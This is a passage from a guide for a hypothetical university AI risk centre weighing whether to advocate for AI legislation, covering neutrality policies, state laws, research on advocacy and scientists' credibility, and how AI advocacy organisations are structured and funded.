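British policies are usually shorter, and their exceptions vary. York St John will not "normally" take a position, which leaves it wide discretion. Bristol allows one if the trustees expressly agree, so a centre there would know whom to ask. Falmouth may speak where necessary to advance its "mission, vision, and values", which could cover many subjects. Birmingham promises not to affiliate with organisations that would commit it to a particular view on contested matters. A Birmingham centre should check whether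 joining a coalition for an AI treaty would break that promise, even if the coalition would satisfy the Charity Commission.

If a policy doesn't mention centres, the administration will probably decide whether it covers them. The Kalven committee wrote about "the university" and never mentioned departments. In October 2020 President Robert Zimmer told Chicago's staff that the principle also bound "departments, schools, centers, and divisions", according to an opinion article in the student newspaper, the Chicago Maroon. The writer John K. Wilson argues that this betrayed a report meant only for top administrators. Leiter replies that Zimmer merely made explicit what people at Chicago had long understood. The report's literal wording supports Wilson, but the committee's worry about outvoted minorities applies more strongly to a department than to a whole university.

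In the *Maroon* article, an anonymous member of the research staff feared that Zimmer's reading would obstruct research. Funders expect proposals to be relevant to policy, and the university has to endorse each proposal before it goes out, so an administrator might block a trial of free health care because it implied a view on health policy. The fear seems exaggerated, because a university that signs a grant application approves the budget and the ethics, not the hypothesis. But an overcautious official could still do harm at that stage, and a centre planning research on AI licensing should get written confirmation that neutrality plays no part in grant approval.

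### When a government imposes neutrality

Indiana, North Carolina and Utah require their public universities to be neutral, and other states have written broader restrictions. A 2023 Florida law bars public universities from spending state or federal money to promote or engage in "political or social activism". The state university system's board defined this to include activity that aims to change or preserve government policy, where the university endorses or promotes a position. Larkfield's bill letter would fit that definition almost exactly. Using a private gift might not avoid the restriction, because state money usually pays for the centre's offices, computers and part of its salaries.

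Ohio's Senate Bill 1, signed in March 2025, requires public universities to declare that they will not, as institutions, endorse or oppose any "controversial belief or policy", meaning one that is the subject of political controversy. Its examples include climate policy, immigration and abortion. AI is not among them, but the list is open-ended, and after an election in which many voters had AI on their minds, a centre could hardly argue that AI law was uncontroversial. The law exempts matters that directly affect the institution's funding or its mission of discovering, improving and disseminating knowledge, which is how the Kalven committee defined a university's mission.

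The federal government tried to obtain a similar promise by agreement. In October 2025 the Trump administration sent nine universities a "Compact for Academic Excellence in Higher Education" and offered signatories favourable treatment in federal funding. Its neutrality clause would have required all employees acting as university representatives to abstain from "actions or speech" about social and political events unless the events directly affected the university. This would have restricted what a centre director could say on behalf of her centre, even on subjects she had studied for years.

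Seven of the nine declined within three weeks, and none had signed by the end of 2025. The compact is an offer, not a law, so a university that hasn't signed has no obligations under it. Dartmouth was one of the seven, although it already had its own policy of restraint. Its president, Sian Beilock, objected to a compact with the government whichever party was in power.

The AAUP makes the same distinction. It sees no general threat to academic freedom when a university chooses to stay silent, but regards a legislative ban on statements as censorship. It also warns that vague bans will discourage individual academics from speaking. It adds that American universities first claimed neutrality around 1900 to protect reform-minded professors from businessmen and politicians who wanted to dismiss them. A rule that legislators impose to control universities reverses that purpose.

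Supporters of these laws can reply that state institutions shouldn't use public money to campaign against the elected government's policies. The AAUP's argument is stronger in principle than in court, because a public university is part of the state and has little constitutional protection against its own legislature. Greatrix observes that voluntary neutrality hasn't helped American universities escape attack from an unfriendly government.

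### Applying the policies to Larkfield's letter

The director who wants to endorse the FRONTIER Act's successor will probably argue that AI law is within her centre's expertise and that it affects the university's mission. Both arguments are partly true, but neither justifies everything in the letter.

Larkfield's researchers know how companies test models and where the tests fail, so they can judge whether the bill's audits would find anything. But they have no special knowledge of whether federal law should override state law. That is one of the bill's most disputed questions, and the university's constitutional lawyers may well disagree with them about it. If the centre signed a letter urging Congress to pass the bill, it would be taking a position on both the audits and the override of state law. At Dartmouth, where expertise may count, the centre would have a reasonable case for issuing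 a statement about audits, but a poor case for endorsing the whole bill.

The bill doesn't have much effect on the university either, because universities don't train models large enough for it to cover. It also wouldn't change whom the university admits or what it teaches. A neutral university could properly comment on a bill that required university laboratories to obtain licences, or obliged companies to give academics access to frontier models, because these provisions would directly affect research. Under Harvard's guidance, though, whether a subject falls within the core function is a separate question from who may speak about it. Larkfield should take the issue to the government relations office, which might draft a letter about access for the president to sign.

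Some of Larkfield's staff would reuse the extinction argument they tried under charity law, this time citing the Kalven exception for threats to "the very mission of the university". But the Kalven committee had in mind threats from people trying to restrict free inquiry. It wrote during the Vietnam War, when nuclear weapons could already have destroyed Chicago, and still saw a heavy presumption against the university taking positions.

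Under Harvard's wording, the licensing report is safe if the evidence supports its recommendation. The committee evidence is also fairly safe when it presents the centre's research, and the director can give her own opinion of a bill if she says that she isn't speaking for the centre. The bill letter very likely breaks the policy. Attaching a study would help, because the guidance favours work that links to evidence, but a letter written mainly to declare the centre's support still resembles the School of Public Health example. The write-in drive breaks the policy more clearly, since it asks the public to act on an endorsement that the centre isn't allowed to make.

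Smaller acts can also break Harvard's policy. Its guidance treats most reposts on an official social media account as taking a side, so whoever runs Larkfield's account shouldn't share a campaign group's call to pass the bill. The centre may link to a researcher's newspaper article if it regularly features such pieces, and the director may praise a colleague's work for its influence on policy without endorsing the policy.

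If the wording leaves room for doubt, the director should ask a question that the provost can answer quickly:

"The centre would like to send the attached analysis of the bill's audit provisions to the House committee. It reports our research, identifies two weaknesses and takes no position on whether Congress should pass the bill. May we send it in the centre's name? If not, may the authors send it in their own names, with their titles and a disclaimer?"

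The director should also find out whether the university has let other units take sides on legislation, because outsiders will make the comparison. Dartmouth filed a brief supporting Harvard in its lawsuit over federal research funding, and a college spokesperson said that restraint doesn't prevent action in support of the college's mission. In *Judgement and Restraint*, an article in Dartmouth's student newspaper, Menna (2026) accepted that this philosophy was coherent but wondered whether he could recognise it in practice. The brief was easy to defend because research funding is clearly a university's own business. A university that can't explain its other choices as easily will be in a weak position when it refuses to let the centre take sides.

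The free speech guidance gives a centre in England a further reason to ask for consistent treatment. Institutional neutrality is not a legal duty there, though Arif Ahmed, the Office for Students' director for freedom of speech, has said there is "a lot of value" in it. An English university without a neutrality policy could still refuse the letter under charity law. The model policy in Alumni for Free Speech's *The pressing need for institutional neutrality at your university* (2026) covers a university's component parts, so a university that adopts it will bind its centres too.

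### Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory

The University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory (XLab), founded by the physicist Daniel Holz, is in effect an AI risk centre, though it also studies nuclear war, engineered pandemics and climate change. It is part of the Physical Sciences Division, according to a university job advertisement. On Zimmer's reading of the Kalven Report, neutrality binds both the laboratory and the division, so XLab could not endorse the FRONTIER Act in its own name unless the bill affected the university's core work.

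XLab can still do plenty under a neutrality policy. It teaches an undergraduate class called "Are we doomed?", supports student research during the academic year and runs a ten-week summer fellowship that has taken more than 100 students since 2022, according to Physics Today's *Multidisciplinary teams seek ways to mitigate existential threats* (2026). Some of those students have studied deception in AI systems. The laboratory also helps organise conferences, including one in 2025 at which Nobel laureates issued a declaration on preventing nuclear war. The laureates acted as individuals in a forum the laboratory helped provide, which is almost exactly the arrangement Kalven's committee recommended.

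XLab's funding is a harder test of neutrality. One funder is the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI training. That July, the institute recommended a $380,000 grant for a postdoctoral fellowship, undergraduate courses and the summer programme (Future of Life Institute, *The University of Chicago*, 2023). A neutral university can accept money from a campaigning organisation for teaching and research, but it would have much more trouble defending a grant to build support for a pause, even if the laboratory never signed a letter.

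Holz can also speak as a physicist under a neutrality policy. He has chaired the board that sets the Doomsday Clock for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a separate non-profit that regularly tells governments what they should do about nuclear weapons and AI.

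## Weighing the effect of advocacy on credibility

A centre can follow every rule on charity, tax, grants and neutrality and still lose credibility by campaigning. Holz is free to help set the Doomsday Clock, but a senator who dislikes its warnings may start to doubt his physics as well. Legislators ask researchers for evidence because they expect to hear what the researchers found, whichever side it helps. If a letter on a bill weakens that expectation, Larkfield could lose invitations that were more valuable than the letter.

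Communication researchers and economists have run several experiments in the past decade or so on how advocacy affects credibility. Nearly all concern climate change, public health or party politics, and most participants were American. Nobody seems to have published an experiment on how campaigning affects trust in AI researchers, so a director has to reason from other fields.

### Recommending a policy

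John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University ran the best-known experiment in 2014 and published it in 2017. According to Jacobs, in *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility*, 1,235 Americans read a short biography of a fictional Dr Dave Wilson, described to some as a climate scientist and to others as a television station's chief meteorologist. Each then read one of six Facebook posts under his name. One post only reported that atmospheric carbon dioxide had passed 400 parts per million. Another described the risks of climate change, a third weighed two policies, and a fourth urged action without saying what kind. The other two each endorsed a specific policy, either limiting power plants' emissions or building more nuclear plants.

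Wilson lost credibility only when he called for nuclear plants, and the Eos article *Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy, study suggests* calls even that loss slight. Most of the posts did not significantly change trust in climate scientists generally. Just over half of Americans opposed new nuclear plants at the time, so Kotcher's team thought people might accept advocacy by scientists but object to a particular position.

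One of the researchers described the study's limits in *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*, published in The Conversation. Each participant saw a single post that was easy to ignore, and participants rated all six posts as more scientific than political. The team did not test any openly partisan posts. It also portrayed Wilson as an older white man, who may lose less credibility by advocating than a woman or a non-white scientist would. Conservatives found him less credible than other people did, whether or not he advocated anything.

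Eos adds that people might have reacted differently if the statement had come from an institution. Larkfield's letter on the bill would come from an institution, so the study is better evidence about the director's personal letter than about the centre's. *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017) reports that Simon Donner, a climate scientist who wrote a commentary on the study, welcomed the findings but warned against taking them as "a green light" to speak without considering the repercussions.

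Much of the same team ran a larger follow-up in late 2015. In *Controversy matters*, Beall, Myers and colleagues (2017) showed 2,453 Americans a newspaper article by Dr Wilson, now presented as an expert on flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. Some versions described only the dangers. Others also called for a law, either one that most people would accept, such as signs in restaurants about hand washing, or one that many would dispute, such as compulsory annual flu jabs. Participants then rated his credibility on an eight-point scale. The table gives the change in rating compared with the version that described only the dangers.

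| Topic | Widely acceptable law | Disputed law |
|---|---|---|
| Flu | +0.22 (could be chance) | −0.38 |
| Marijuana | −0.05 (could be chance) | +0.17 (could be chance) |
| Severe weather | +0.28 | +0.26 |
| Climate change | +0.29 | +0.01 (could be chance) |

Calling for a law raised Wilson's credibility in three of the eight comparisons and lowered it in one. The loss, over flu jabs, was small but noticeable, at about a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers are spread). Readers' beliefs about his motives explained part of the effects, especially whether he wanted to serve the public and whether he wanted to persuade it. The team later discovered that it had labelled the credibility scale's eight buttons with only seven numbers, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

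A law that requires developers to report serious incidents is probably closer to the hand-washing signs, and a ban on superintelligence is closer to compulsory vaccination. But the same kind of disputed law reduced Wilson's credibility on flu and raised it on severe weather, and nobody could have predicted the size of either effect from the wording alone. A director can reasonably conclude that recommending a policy is less dangerous than many academics fear, and that the choice of policy matters more than the decision to recommend one.

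### Taking a party's side

Endorsing a politician did much more damage. In October 2020 the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. For *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, Zhang (2023) recruited 4,260 Americans in summer 2021. He showed half of them a summary of the endorsement and the rest an announcement about *Nature*'s new visual design, and analysed the 3,885 who preferred either Biden or Donald Trump.

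Among Trump supporters, a message about the endorsement lowered trust in *Nature* as a well-informed source by 0.85 standard deviations and trust in its impartiality by 0.63. Biden supporters' trust barely rose. Zhang also offered participants articles on how well vaccines worked against new Covid variants. Among Trump supporters who had not seen the message, 37% asked for *Nature*'s article, and the message reduced that share by 14 percentage points. The message did not noticeably change participants' opinions of either candidate.

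Trump supporters also trusted American scientists in general slightly less, rating them 0.13 standard deviations lower on being informed and 0.16 lower on being unbiased. This is the weakest of the main findings. Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin reran Zhang's analysis in *A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise"* (2024). They confirmed the loss of trust in *Nature* but found weaker evidence that it spread to scientists generally. Zhang points out that he measured reactions only once, so the effect may fade, and that his sample had too many Biden supporters. He also did not test whether the same criticism of Trump without an endorsement would have reduced trust as much.

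The loss was two to three times as large among Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement very unlikely as among those who were sure *Nature* had made one. If this applies elsewhere, a centre known for staying out of politics has the most to lose from its first endorsement, and a body that everyone already sees as a campaigner has less to lose.

Zhang thinks his result is consistent with Kotcher's because the two experiments tested different degrees of advocacy. He relies on a scale Donner proposed in 2014, which runs from reporting findings, through supporting policies, to urging people to use political tactics such as voting or protest. Larkfield's write-in drive ranks higher on that scale than its bill letter because the drive asks the public to act, although it names no party.

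Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2025), in *Politicized scientists*, found a similar penalty for academics who express their politics on social media. They first analysed posts by 98,000 scientists on Twitter (now X) between 2016 and 2022 and found a great deal of political expression. They then asked 4,000 Americans and 135 journalists to rate invented academic profiles with different political affiliations. The neutral profiles got the highest credibility ratings. The stronger the political posts, the less people trusted the academic and the research, especially people who supported the other side.

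Alabrese and colleagues also surveyed scientists, who knew about the credibility penalty but saw benefits in posting anyway. The scientists broadly agreed that academics should limit political comment outside their expertise. An AI researcher's expertise covers audits of frontier models but probably not the President, and people who follow her for posts about audits will also see her posts about the President.

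American tax law and British charity law forbid universities from endorsing a candidate as *Nature* did, so only individual academics can choose to do so. Larkfield's director could lawfully have endorsed Alex Bores in June, but Republican congressional staff who learned of it might have read her next submission on incident reporting with more suspicion.

### What people say they want from scientists

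Surveys show more support for scientists in public life than these penalties might suggest. *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (Cologna, Mede and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 71,922 people conducted between November 2022 and August 2023. Average trust in scientists was 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, and no country's average was low. While 78% thought scientists were qualified and 57% thought most of them were honest, only 42% thought they paid attention to other people's views.

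In the same survey, 83% agreed that scientists should communicate with the public about science. 23% disagreed that scientists should actively advocate specific policies, and 21% disagreed that they should be more involved in making policy. About a quarter of respondents neither agreed nor disagreed on such questions, so roughly half were in favour. Support was lower among right-leaning and conservative respondents and much higher among people who already trusted scientists.

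These figures are less useful to a centre director than they seem. The survey counted economists, historians and psychologists as scientists, and its questions mentioned neither AI nor any particular policy. People may like the idea of scientists advocating policies but dislike the policy a scientist advocates, as Kotcher's participants did with nuclear power.

A crisis can also increase public demand for policy based on science while making people more doubtful about scientists taking part in politics. *An anchor in troubled times*, which compares German surveys from before and during the pandemic, reports that the share of people who wanted political decisions based on science rose from 56% in September 2019 to 81% in April 2020. Agreement that "It is not up to scientists to get involved in politics" also rose significantly. After a serious AI accident, researchers might likewise find great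 demand for their findings and growing suspicion of their opinions.

### How far the findings carry over to AI

In 2025 researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center reported that Americans viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, largely because they worried about unintended consequences. But opinions of AI scientists divided less along party lines. That division may have grown since, because AI became a major issue in the 2026 elections and the Trump administration has taken a side on licensing. If it has, a letter supporting licences now carries some of the risk that Zhang measured, even though it mentions no candidate.

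A letter's effect on credibility can also depend on who sponsors the bill it addresses. If Trahan reintroduces the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte, praise for its audit rules will look more partisan than it did in August, though the audits may be just as good.

Dr Wilson had another advantage, because climate scientists overwhelmingly agree that people are warming the planet. AI researchers have no similar agreement about catastrophic risk. Other professors are therefore likely to publicly contradict a Larkfield researcher who calls for a pause, and none of these experiments measured how that affects credibility.

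Those colleagues may matter more to her than the public does. Messling, Lu and van Eck (2025), in *Advocacy*, drew on interviews in 2018 with 47 American and British climate scientists and science communicators. Some feared that advocacy would make other scientists suspect their research was biased, which could damage their careers because peers decide whose work is sound. Interviewees also suggested that some scientists complain of bias only when they dislike the implications of a result. Both problems are likely in AI, where a junior researcher's reviewers may include people who think catastrophic risk is a distraction and others who work for the companies she wants regulated.

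A university post probably makes a researcher more credible to the public. Beall and colleagues cite earlier research by Critchley in which people thought university scientists more benevolent than privately funded ones and trusted them more. They also cite evidence that people trust speakers who seem to be arguing against their own interests. This helps an engineer at an AI company who supports the Sanders bill. Larkfield's staff may be trusted less because their jobs depend on donors who think AI is dangerous, and critics will point this out. The centre's best available response is to list its funders on anything that recommends a law.

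Many people can doubt scientists' motives even when the science is well established. *There is not one public*, a 2026 paper on scientists' credibility in the United States, cites a 2016 Pew survey in which only 23% of Americans thought that concern for the public's best interests influenced climate scientists' findings most of the time.

The largest gap in the evidence is that none of these experiments tested legislators, their staff or civil servants, who decide which researchers to invite. Alabrese and colleagues did include journalists. Staff meet lobbyists every day and may not mind an expert with an opinion as long as her facts are reliable, or they may treat her as a campaigner and look elsewhere for neutral advice. Larkfield could learn something by asking the committee staff it already knows.

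### Issue advocates and honest brokers

In a 2007 book, the American political scientist Roger Pielke distinguished four roles a scientist can choose between. When a legislator is deciding what to do about frontier models, a pure scientist publishes her findings on how models behave in tests and leaves the legislator to find them. A science arbiter answers factual questions, such as whether current tests can detect deception. An issue advocate argues for one policy, perhaps a licensing bill. An honest broker of policy options sets out the options of licensing, compulsory testing, incident reporting, legal liability and no new law, and explains what each would probably achieve.

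Pielke distinguishes issue advocates, scientists who try to narrow the range of policy choices, from honest brokers, who try to widen or clarify it. He accepted advocacy, since democracies need people to argue for policies, but he objected to "stealth" advocacy, in which a scientist claims only to report the science while presenting it so that one policy seems to follow. "The evidence shows that we must license frontier models" is a fair example, because evidence alone can't determine how much risk a country should accept.

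The first two roles suit problems where people share a goal and the facts are fairly certain. Neither is true of AI legislation, so a researcher who engages with it will usually have to choose between advocacy and brokering. Brokering is hard for one person, who rarely knows every option equally well, and Pielke thought groups of experts did it better. Larkfield has ten people, but nearly all of them think frontier models are dangerous and the law too weak. To broker options credibly, it would need a co-author who doubts both claims to write part of the report.

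Post and Bienzeisler (2024), in *The Honest Broker versus the Epistocrat*, compared two ways scientists can give policy advice. An "epistocrat" claims to prove that a policy is right, which leaves the public nothing to debate. An honest broker presents a policy option but separates scientific claims from political ones, and admits that one discipline covers only part of the problem. The broker's style reduced political polarisation in trust, mainly by raising trust among the people whose politics the advice challenged most.

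Their honest broker, unlike Pielke's, may present a single option, so the result is more useful to Larkfield, whose licensing report ends with a recommendation. Larkfield could write, "On our evidence, a licence would catch dangerous models that voluntary testing misses; whether that is worth the delay is for Congress to decide." This keeps the recommendation and avoids the epistocrat's claim. The experiment was not about AI, but following the advice takes little effort.

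Beall and colleagues describe a study by Rabinovich and others in which the audience's expectations also mattered. People who believed that climate scientists aimed to inform the public trusted them less after a persuasive message. Those who believed the scientists aimed to persuade responded well to a persuasive message and badly to a purely informative one. A centre that calls itself a neutral source and campaigns anyway may therefore lose more trust than one that was open about its aims from the start. This fits Zhang's finding about people who had not expected *Nature* to endorse anyone.

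### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report is the largest attempt in this field at restraint from advocacy. At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, governments agreed to commission it, and Yoshua Bengio has chaired it since. The first full edition, published in January 2025, had 96 contributors. Thirty countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, nominated members of its advisory panel. Britain supplied the secretariat, but the independent experts decided the report's content. The second edition, published in February 2026, had more than 100 contributors.

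The International AI Safety Report has a mandate to summarise the scientific evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it creates and which technical methods reduce them. It makes no policy recommendations. Its first edition described an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may impose unnecessary rules if they act early, or act too late if they wait for proof. Readers who favour licensing and those who oppose it can both use that passage. The report is close to Pielke's idea of a broker, except that it leaves the comparison of laws to governments.

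The restraint helped make the report possible. Countries that disagree about regulation could nominate experts because nobody was asking them to accept a policy. Governments then used the first edition as background for the Paris summit of February 2025 and the second for the summit in India a year later. It is hard to trace any particular law to either edition. Restraint also did not guarantee support, since the American government reportedly declined to back the second edition.

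Bengio's own career complicates the argument for silence. He signed the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a pause in March 2023, and the British government still chose him as chair that November. In August 2024, between the interim report and the first full one, he supported SB 1047 in his own name. He kept his opinions out of the report itself, whose mandate excluded them. But he is among the most cited computer scientists in the world, and a government may be less tolerant of advocacy by a postdoc.

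Larkfield could use the method for part of its work by stating at the front of a report that the report assesses evidence and makes no recommendations. The centre would also have to avoid making recommendations in the press release and at the launch. It could still publish separate reports with recommendations, and readers would be able to tell the two kinds apart.

### The argument over restraint by individual experts

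People who favour restraint begin with the harm to others. When one researcher campaigns, some of her audience may trust the whole field less, including colleagues who said nothing. *Science shouldn't be political* takes this view. It accepts that politicised science can still be objective, but argues that political involvement is justified only in the rare cases where science gains more from it than it loses in trust. The evidence that advocacy reduces trust this widely is too thin to support the argument. It comes mainly from research on a famous journal's endorsement of a presidential candidate, and the reproduction of Zhang's study weakened it.

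A better argument for restraint is that expertise has limits. Larkfield went beyond its own when its letter on the bill moved from audits to overriding state law. Some of the climate scientists Messling and colleagues interviewed called advocacy outside one's field a misuse of authority. A legislator who has just heard an expert explain test results may not notice when the expert begins to speak as an ordinary citizen.

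Restraint also protects researchers' access to officials. An official can show a draft to a researcher who is not campaigning against it, and she may get a bad clause removed that she could only have denounced in a public letter. The public can't see this influence, and the researcher may overestimate it. She may also soften her findings so that officials keep inviting her, which damages her credibility in a way that surveys won't measure.

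However, legislators will still hear opinions if academics stay silent, because AI companies employ full-time lobbyists. If independent researchers report only their findings, a legislator learns from the university what a model did in a test and from the developer what to do about it. The researchers who worry most about their credibility are also the most likely to hold back, so the academics who do speak to legislators may be the least careful ones. Researchers can fill some of this gap without endorsing a policy, by giving evidence when invited or setting out a range of options, but a busy legislator may want to know what an independent expert would do.

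Withholding a policy view can also be dishonest. Suppose Larkfield's director has concluded, after ten years' work, that no voluntary scheme will succeed. If she presents five options neutrally to a committee and lets its members assume that she has no preference, she has misled them about something they would want to know. The International AI Safety Report avoids this problem because its readers know that its mandate excludes recommendations, but an individual witness has no such mandate. Some of Messling and colleagues' interviewees went further and described warning the public as a duty of experts and citizens.

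The experiments in *Values in environmental research* suggest that scientists who state their values may also lose credibility with the public. The effect depended on whether people shared the scientist's values, whether her conclusions fitted her values, and whether she was assessing the science or recommending a policy. The paper nevertheless notes that scientists may have an ethical duty to be open about how their values could have influenced their work. A modest loss of trust is a poor reason for experts to hide the basis of their advice.

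On balance, it is better for an individual to speak, within limits. Recommending a policy usually causes a small measured loss of credibility, while siding with a political party causes a large one. Larkfield's director should give her view when a committee asks for it, say which part rests on her research and which on her judgement of acceptable risk, and mention the strongest reason for disagreeing. She should be much slower to endorse candidates or attack politicians, even where the law allows it. She may also decide to limit her advocacy to one recommendation close to her research, such as access for outside testers, and leave other people to argue about federal and state powers.

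A director who believes in speaking out should not press junior colleagues to add their names, because a hostile reviewer can do more harm to a postdoc than to a tenured professor.

### Political retaliation and the Stanford Internet Observatory

Politicians sometimes attack researchers for their public work, and careful wording may not prevent this. The Stanford Internet Observatory, founded in 2019 under Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, studied the abuse of social media. During the 2020 election, it worked with the University of Washington and other partners to track false claims about voting, and they reported some posts to the platforms. It later did similar work on Covid vaccines. Republican politicians accused it of helping the government censor conservatives. The researchers denied this and said the platforms made their own decisions.

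In 2023 the House Judiciary Committee, under Jim Jordan, subpoenaed Stanford for documents, and conservative activists sued the university and its researchers. Stamos stepped down as director that November. In June 2024 the technology newsletter Platformer reported that Stanford was winding the observatory down, had not renewed the contract of its research manager, Renée DiResta, and had told other staff to look for jobs. The legal work had reportedly cost the university millions of dollars.

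Stanford denied that it was dismantling the observatory. It said that work on child safety would continue under new leadership, that the founding grants were running out, and that lawsuits and congressional investigations were chilling academic research. The financial and political explanations are compatible, because investigations make it harder for a centre to raise money, and a centre without money is easier to close. Nobody outside Stanford can say how much each contributed. The University of Washington's centre faced the same committee and stayed open, which suggests that political pressure alone did not decide the outcome at Stanford.

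The case is weak evidence for keeping quiet about legislation, because the observatory got into trouble over its research and its contacts with platforms and officials, not over a campaign for a bill. Ted Cruz's complaint about GovAI similarly cited ordinary policy work, such as replies to federal consultations. An AI risk centre that tests models with a government institute, or reports dangerous behaviour to a regulator, could attract the same attention even if it never wrote to Congress. Advocacy would still make an attack easier, since an opponent could quote a letter supporting a bill as proof that the research was partisan.

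Larkfield can prepare for this more easily than it can avoid it. It should keep a record of what it sends to officials and companies, and why. Before any controversy, the director should ask the university's lawyers whether the university will pay to defend all staff, including those on short contracts. She should also find out how many months the centre could run if its largest funder left during an investigation.

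## Choosing between the university and an advocacy organisation

A director whose university keeps refusing to approve the bill letter may start to think about leaving. An independent campaign group can send such a letter the same afternoon, but it has to find its own money, insurance and lawyers, and it doesn't have a university's name behind it. Larkfield could instead keep its research at the university while one or two people moved the campaigning into a separate body.

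### Five places to put the work

The table compares a university centre with four alternatives: a separate charity, which in the United States would normally make the 501(h) election; a 501(c)(4) organisation, an American form that allows unlimited lobbying; a British company without charitable status; and a charity linked to a campaign body. The running costs are rough estimates for ten people and cover accounts, insurance, legal advice and administration, but not researchers' pay.

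| | Lobbying | Election work | Gifts | Disclosure | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University centre | Only with the university's approval. In England it must support education or research | None for or against a candidate or party | Tax relief for donors | Private US universities describe their lobbying in a public return. UK universities answer freedom of information requests | No set-up cost, but the university usually takes overheads from grants |
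| Separate charity | US: up to $1 million a year, depending on its budget. England: allowed in support of its purposes | None for or against a candidate or party | Tax relief for donors | Public accounts or tax return, usually without donors' names | About $100,000 or £60,000 a year |
| 501(c)(4) organisation | No limit, if it serves the organisation's purposes | Allowed, but not as the main activity | No deduction | Public tax return without donors' names, and federal lobbying reports | About $100,000 a year |
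| UK company without charitable status | No limit | Allowed within election law | No Gift Aid | Public accounts, usually without donors' names | About £40,000 a year |
| Linked charity and campaign body | Each follows its own rules | Campaign body only | Tax relief only for gifts to the charity | Two sets of accounts | About one and a half times the cost of one body |

Tax treatment makes a large difference to fundraising. Gift Aid turns £10,000 from a British taxpayer into £12,500 for a charity, while a company without charitable status receives £10,000. Very large gifts to such a company can also incur inheritance tax during the donor's lifetime. An American donor who pays tax at 32% can save up to $32,000 by giving $100,000 to a charity, but nothing by giving it to a 501(c)(4) organisation. Private foundations can fund a 501(c)(4) organisation's research, but they have to supervise the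 grant closely and can't pay for its lobbying. Campaign bodies therefore depend heavily on individuals willing to give without tax relief.

A community interest company is a poor choice for British founders who want their advocacy group to benefit the public without being a charity, because the regulations on these companies exclude most political campaigning. An ordinary company limited by guarantee, which has members instead of shareholders, has no such restriction.

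Anyone who prefers a charity should write its purposes with campaigning in mind. If campaigning will be a major part of the work, the Charity Commission suggests that the charity spell out in its governing document what it can do, as some human rights charities have done. The document must make clear that campaigning is a means of achieving the charity's purposes.

In the United States, a new charity should usually make the 501(h) election at once, especially if it relies on volunteers to visit legislators.

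### Where the four proposals fit best

Leaving the university would do almost nothing to improve the licensing report or the committee evidence. The university can already approve both, and its library, ethics committee and name all improve them. A 501(c)(4) organisation could publish a more one-sided report, but a legislator would have less reason to believe it.

The bill letter is well suited to a separate American charity. If Larkfield became one and spent $1.5 million a year, the letter would use up little of its lobbying ceilings. The charity could also run the write-in drive four times a year, but a fifth would exceed its grass-roots ceiling of $56,250.

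An English charity set up to protect people from disasters could justify supporting Sobel's bill more easily than a university could, but its trustees would still have to apply the tests in CC9. A non-charitable company needs no such justification, so it could send the letter, run the drive every month and tell the public that only a ban would be enough.

Larkfield would also need a campaign body for election work. A university or charity would have taken a serious risk by thanking Alex Bores on its website two weeks before his primary. A 501(c)(4) organisation could have praised him openly, as long as election work did not become its main activity. The tax code sets no percentage for this, so cautious lawyers advise staying well below half.

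### How five AI groups are organised

The Future of Life Institute has stayed a 501(c)(3) charity while campaigning on a scale that no university centre could match. Its *Financial Statements* show that it spent $46.2 million in 2025, including $26.7 million in grants to other charities and $5.8 million on marketing and communications. One donor provided 99% of its income. The accounts record $45.2 million from the Lightcone Foundation, a related body whose board includes the institute's executive director.

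Its reported lobbying is small by comparison. congress.wiki's *Future of Life Institute*, a compilation of federal filings, puts the total at about $450,000 up to March 2026, all through the law firm Dentons. That is about 1% of what the institute spent in 2025 alone. Longterm Wiki's *Future of Life Institute* reports that the institute's own figure for advocacy in the European Union in 2024 was €446,619, including salaries. Some of the marketing budget may also count as grass-roots lobbying under tax law, but the accounts do not break it down. Even so, a charity with enough money can do a great deal of advocacy without using up its lobbying allowance.

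The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco charity best known for its 2023 statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war, has a sister 501(c)(4) organisation, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The Action Fund dates from 2023, according to Cause IQ's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund*, and registered to lobby Congress that September. It spent $139,139 in its first year and about $2.4 million in 2024, when it raised $3.6 million, according to Siviq, which publishes data from tax returns. The spending totals include research, events and administration as well as lobbying. In 2024 the Action Fund was also an official co-sponsor of SB 1047, a role that most university lawyers would not have approved.

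Encode, another sponsor of that bill, began as a youth movement and is now a non-profit corporation with its own lobbyists in Washington. Encode AI (2025) reported $50,000 of lobbying costs for the second quarter of 2025. Its two lobbyists worked on an annual defence bill, a law against intimate images posted without consent, and the attempt to override state AI laws in that year's tax and spending bill. congress.wiki's *Encode AI Corporation* lists $90,000 across three filings. These sums understate Encode's advocacy because much of its best-known work has been in California, and Venable points out that federal reports leave out state lobbying.

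ControlAI began in Britain and campaigns for a ban on superintelligence by approaching legislators directly. It calls the UK its "proof of concept" and says it is repeating the method in the United States, Canada and Germany. Its American arm is a separate non-profit corporation that registered its own lobbyists from July 2025 and hired an outside firm in March 2026. ControlAI makes a strong claim for its method, but Sobel's bill has not gained the government's support, so there is evidence so far only that the campaign has won attention in Parliament, not that it has changed the law.

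PauseAI is a protest movement that began in the Netherlands in 2023. It is a foundation there and has national groups elsewhere, including a separate American organisation. It depends much more on volunteers than the other four do, so its spending would be a poor measure of how much it lobbies. A hundred volunteers who each visit a legislator may cost it almost nothing.

All these sums are small beside what companies spend. Washington lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, and Microsoft, Meta and Google led the spending, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). A Larkfield campaign body with two lobbyists would not change that balance much, but it might still influence a clause that companies hadn't noticed or that few legislators understood.

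### The political action committees

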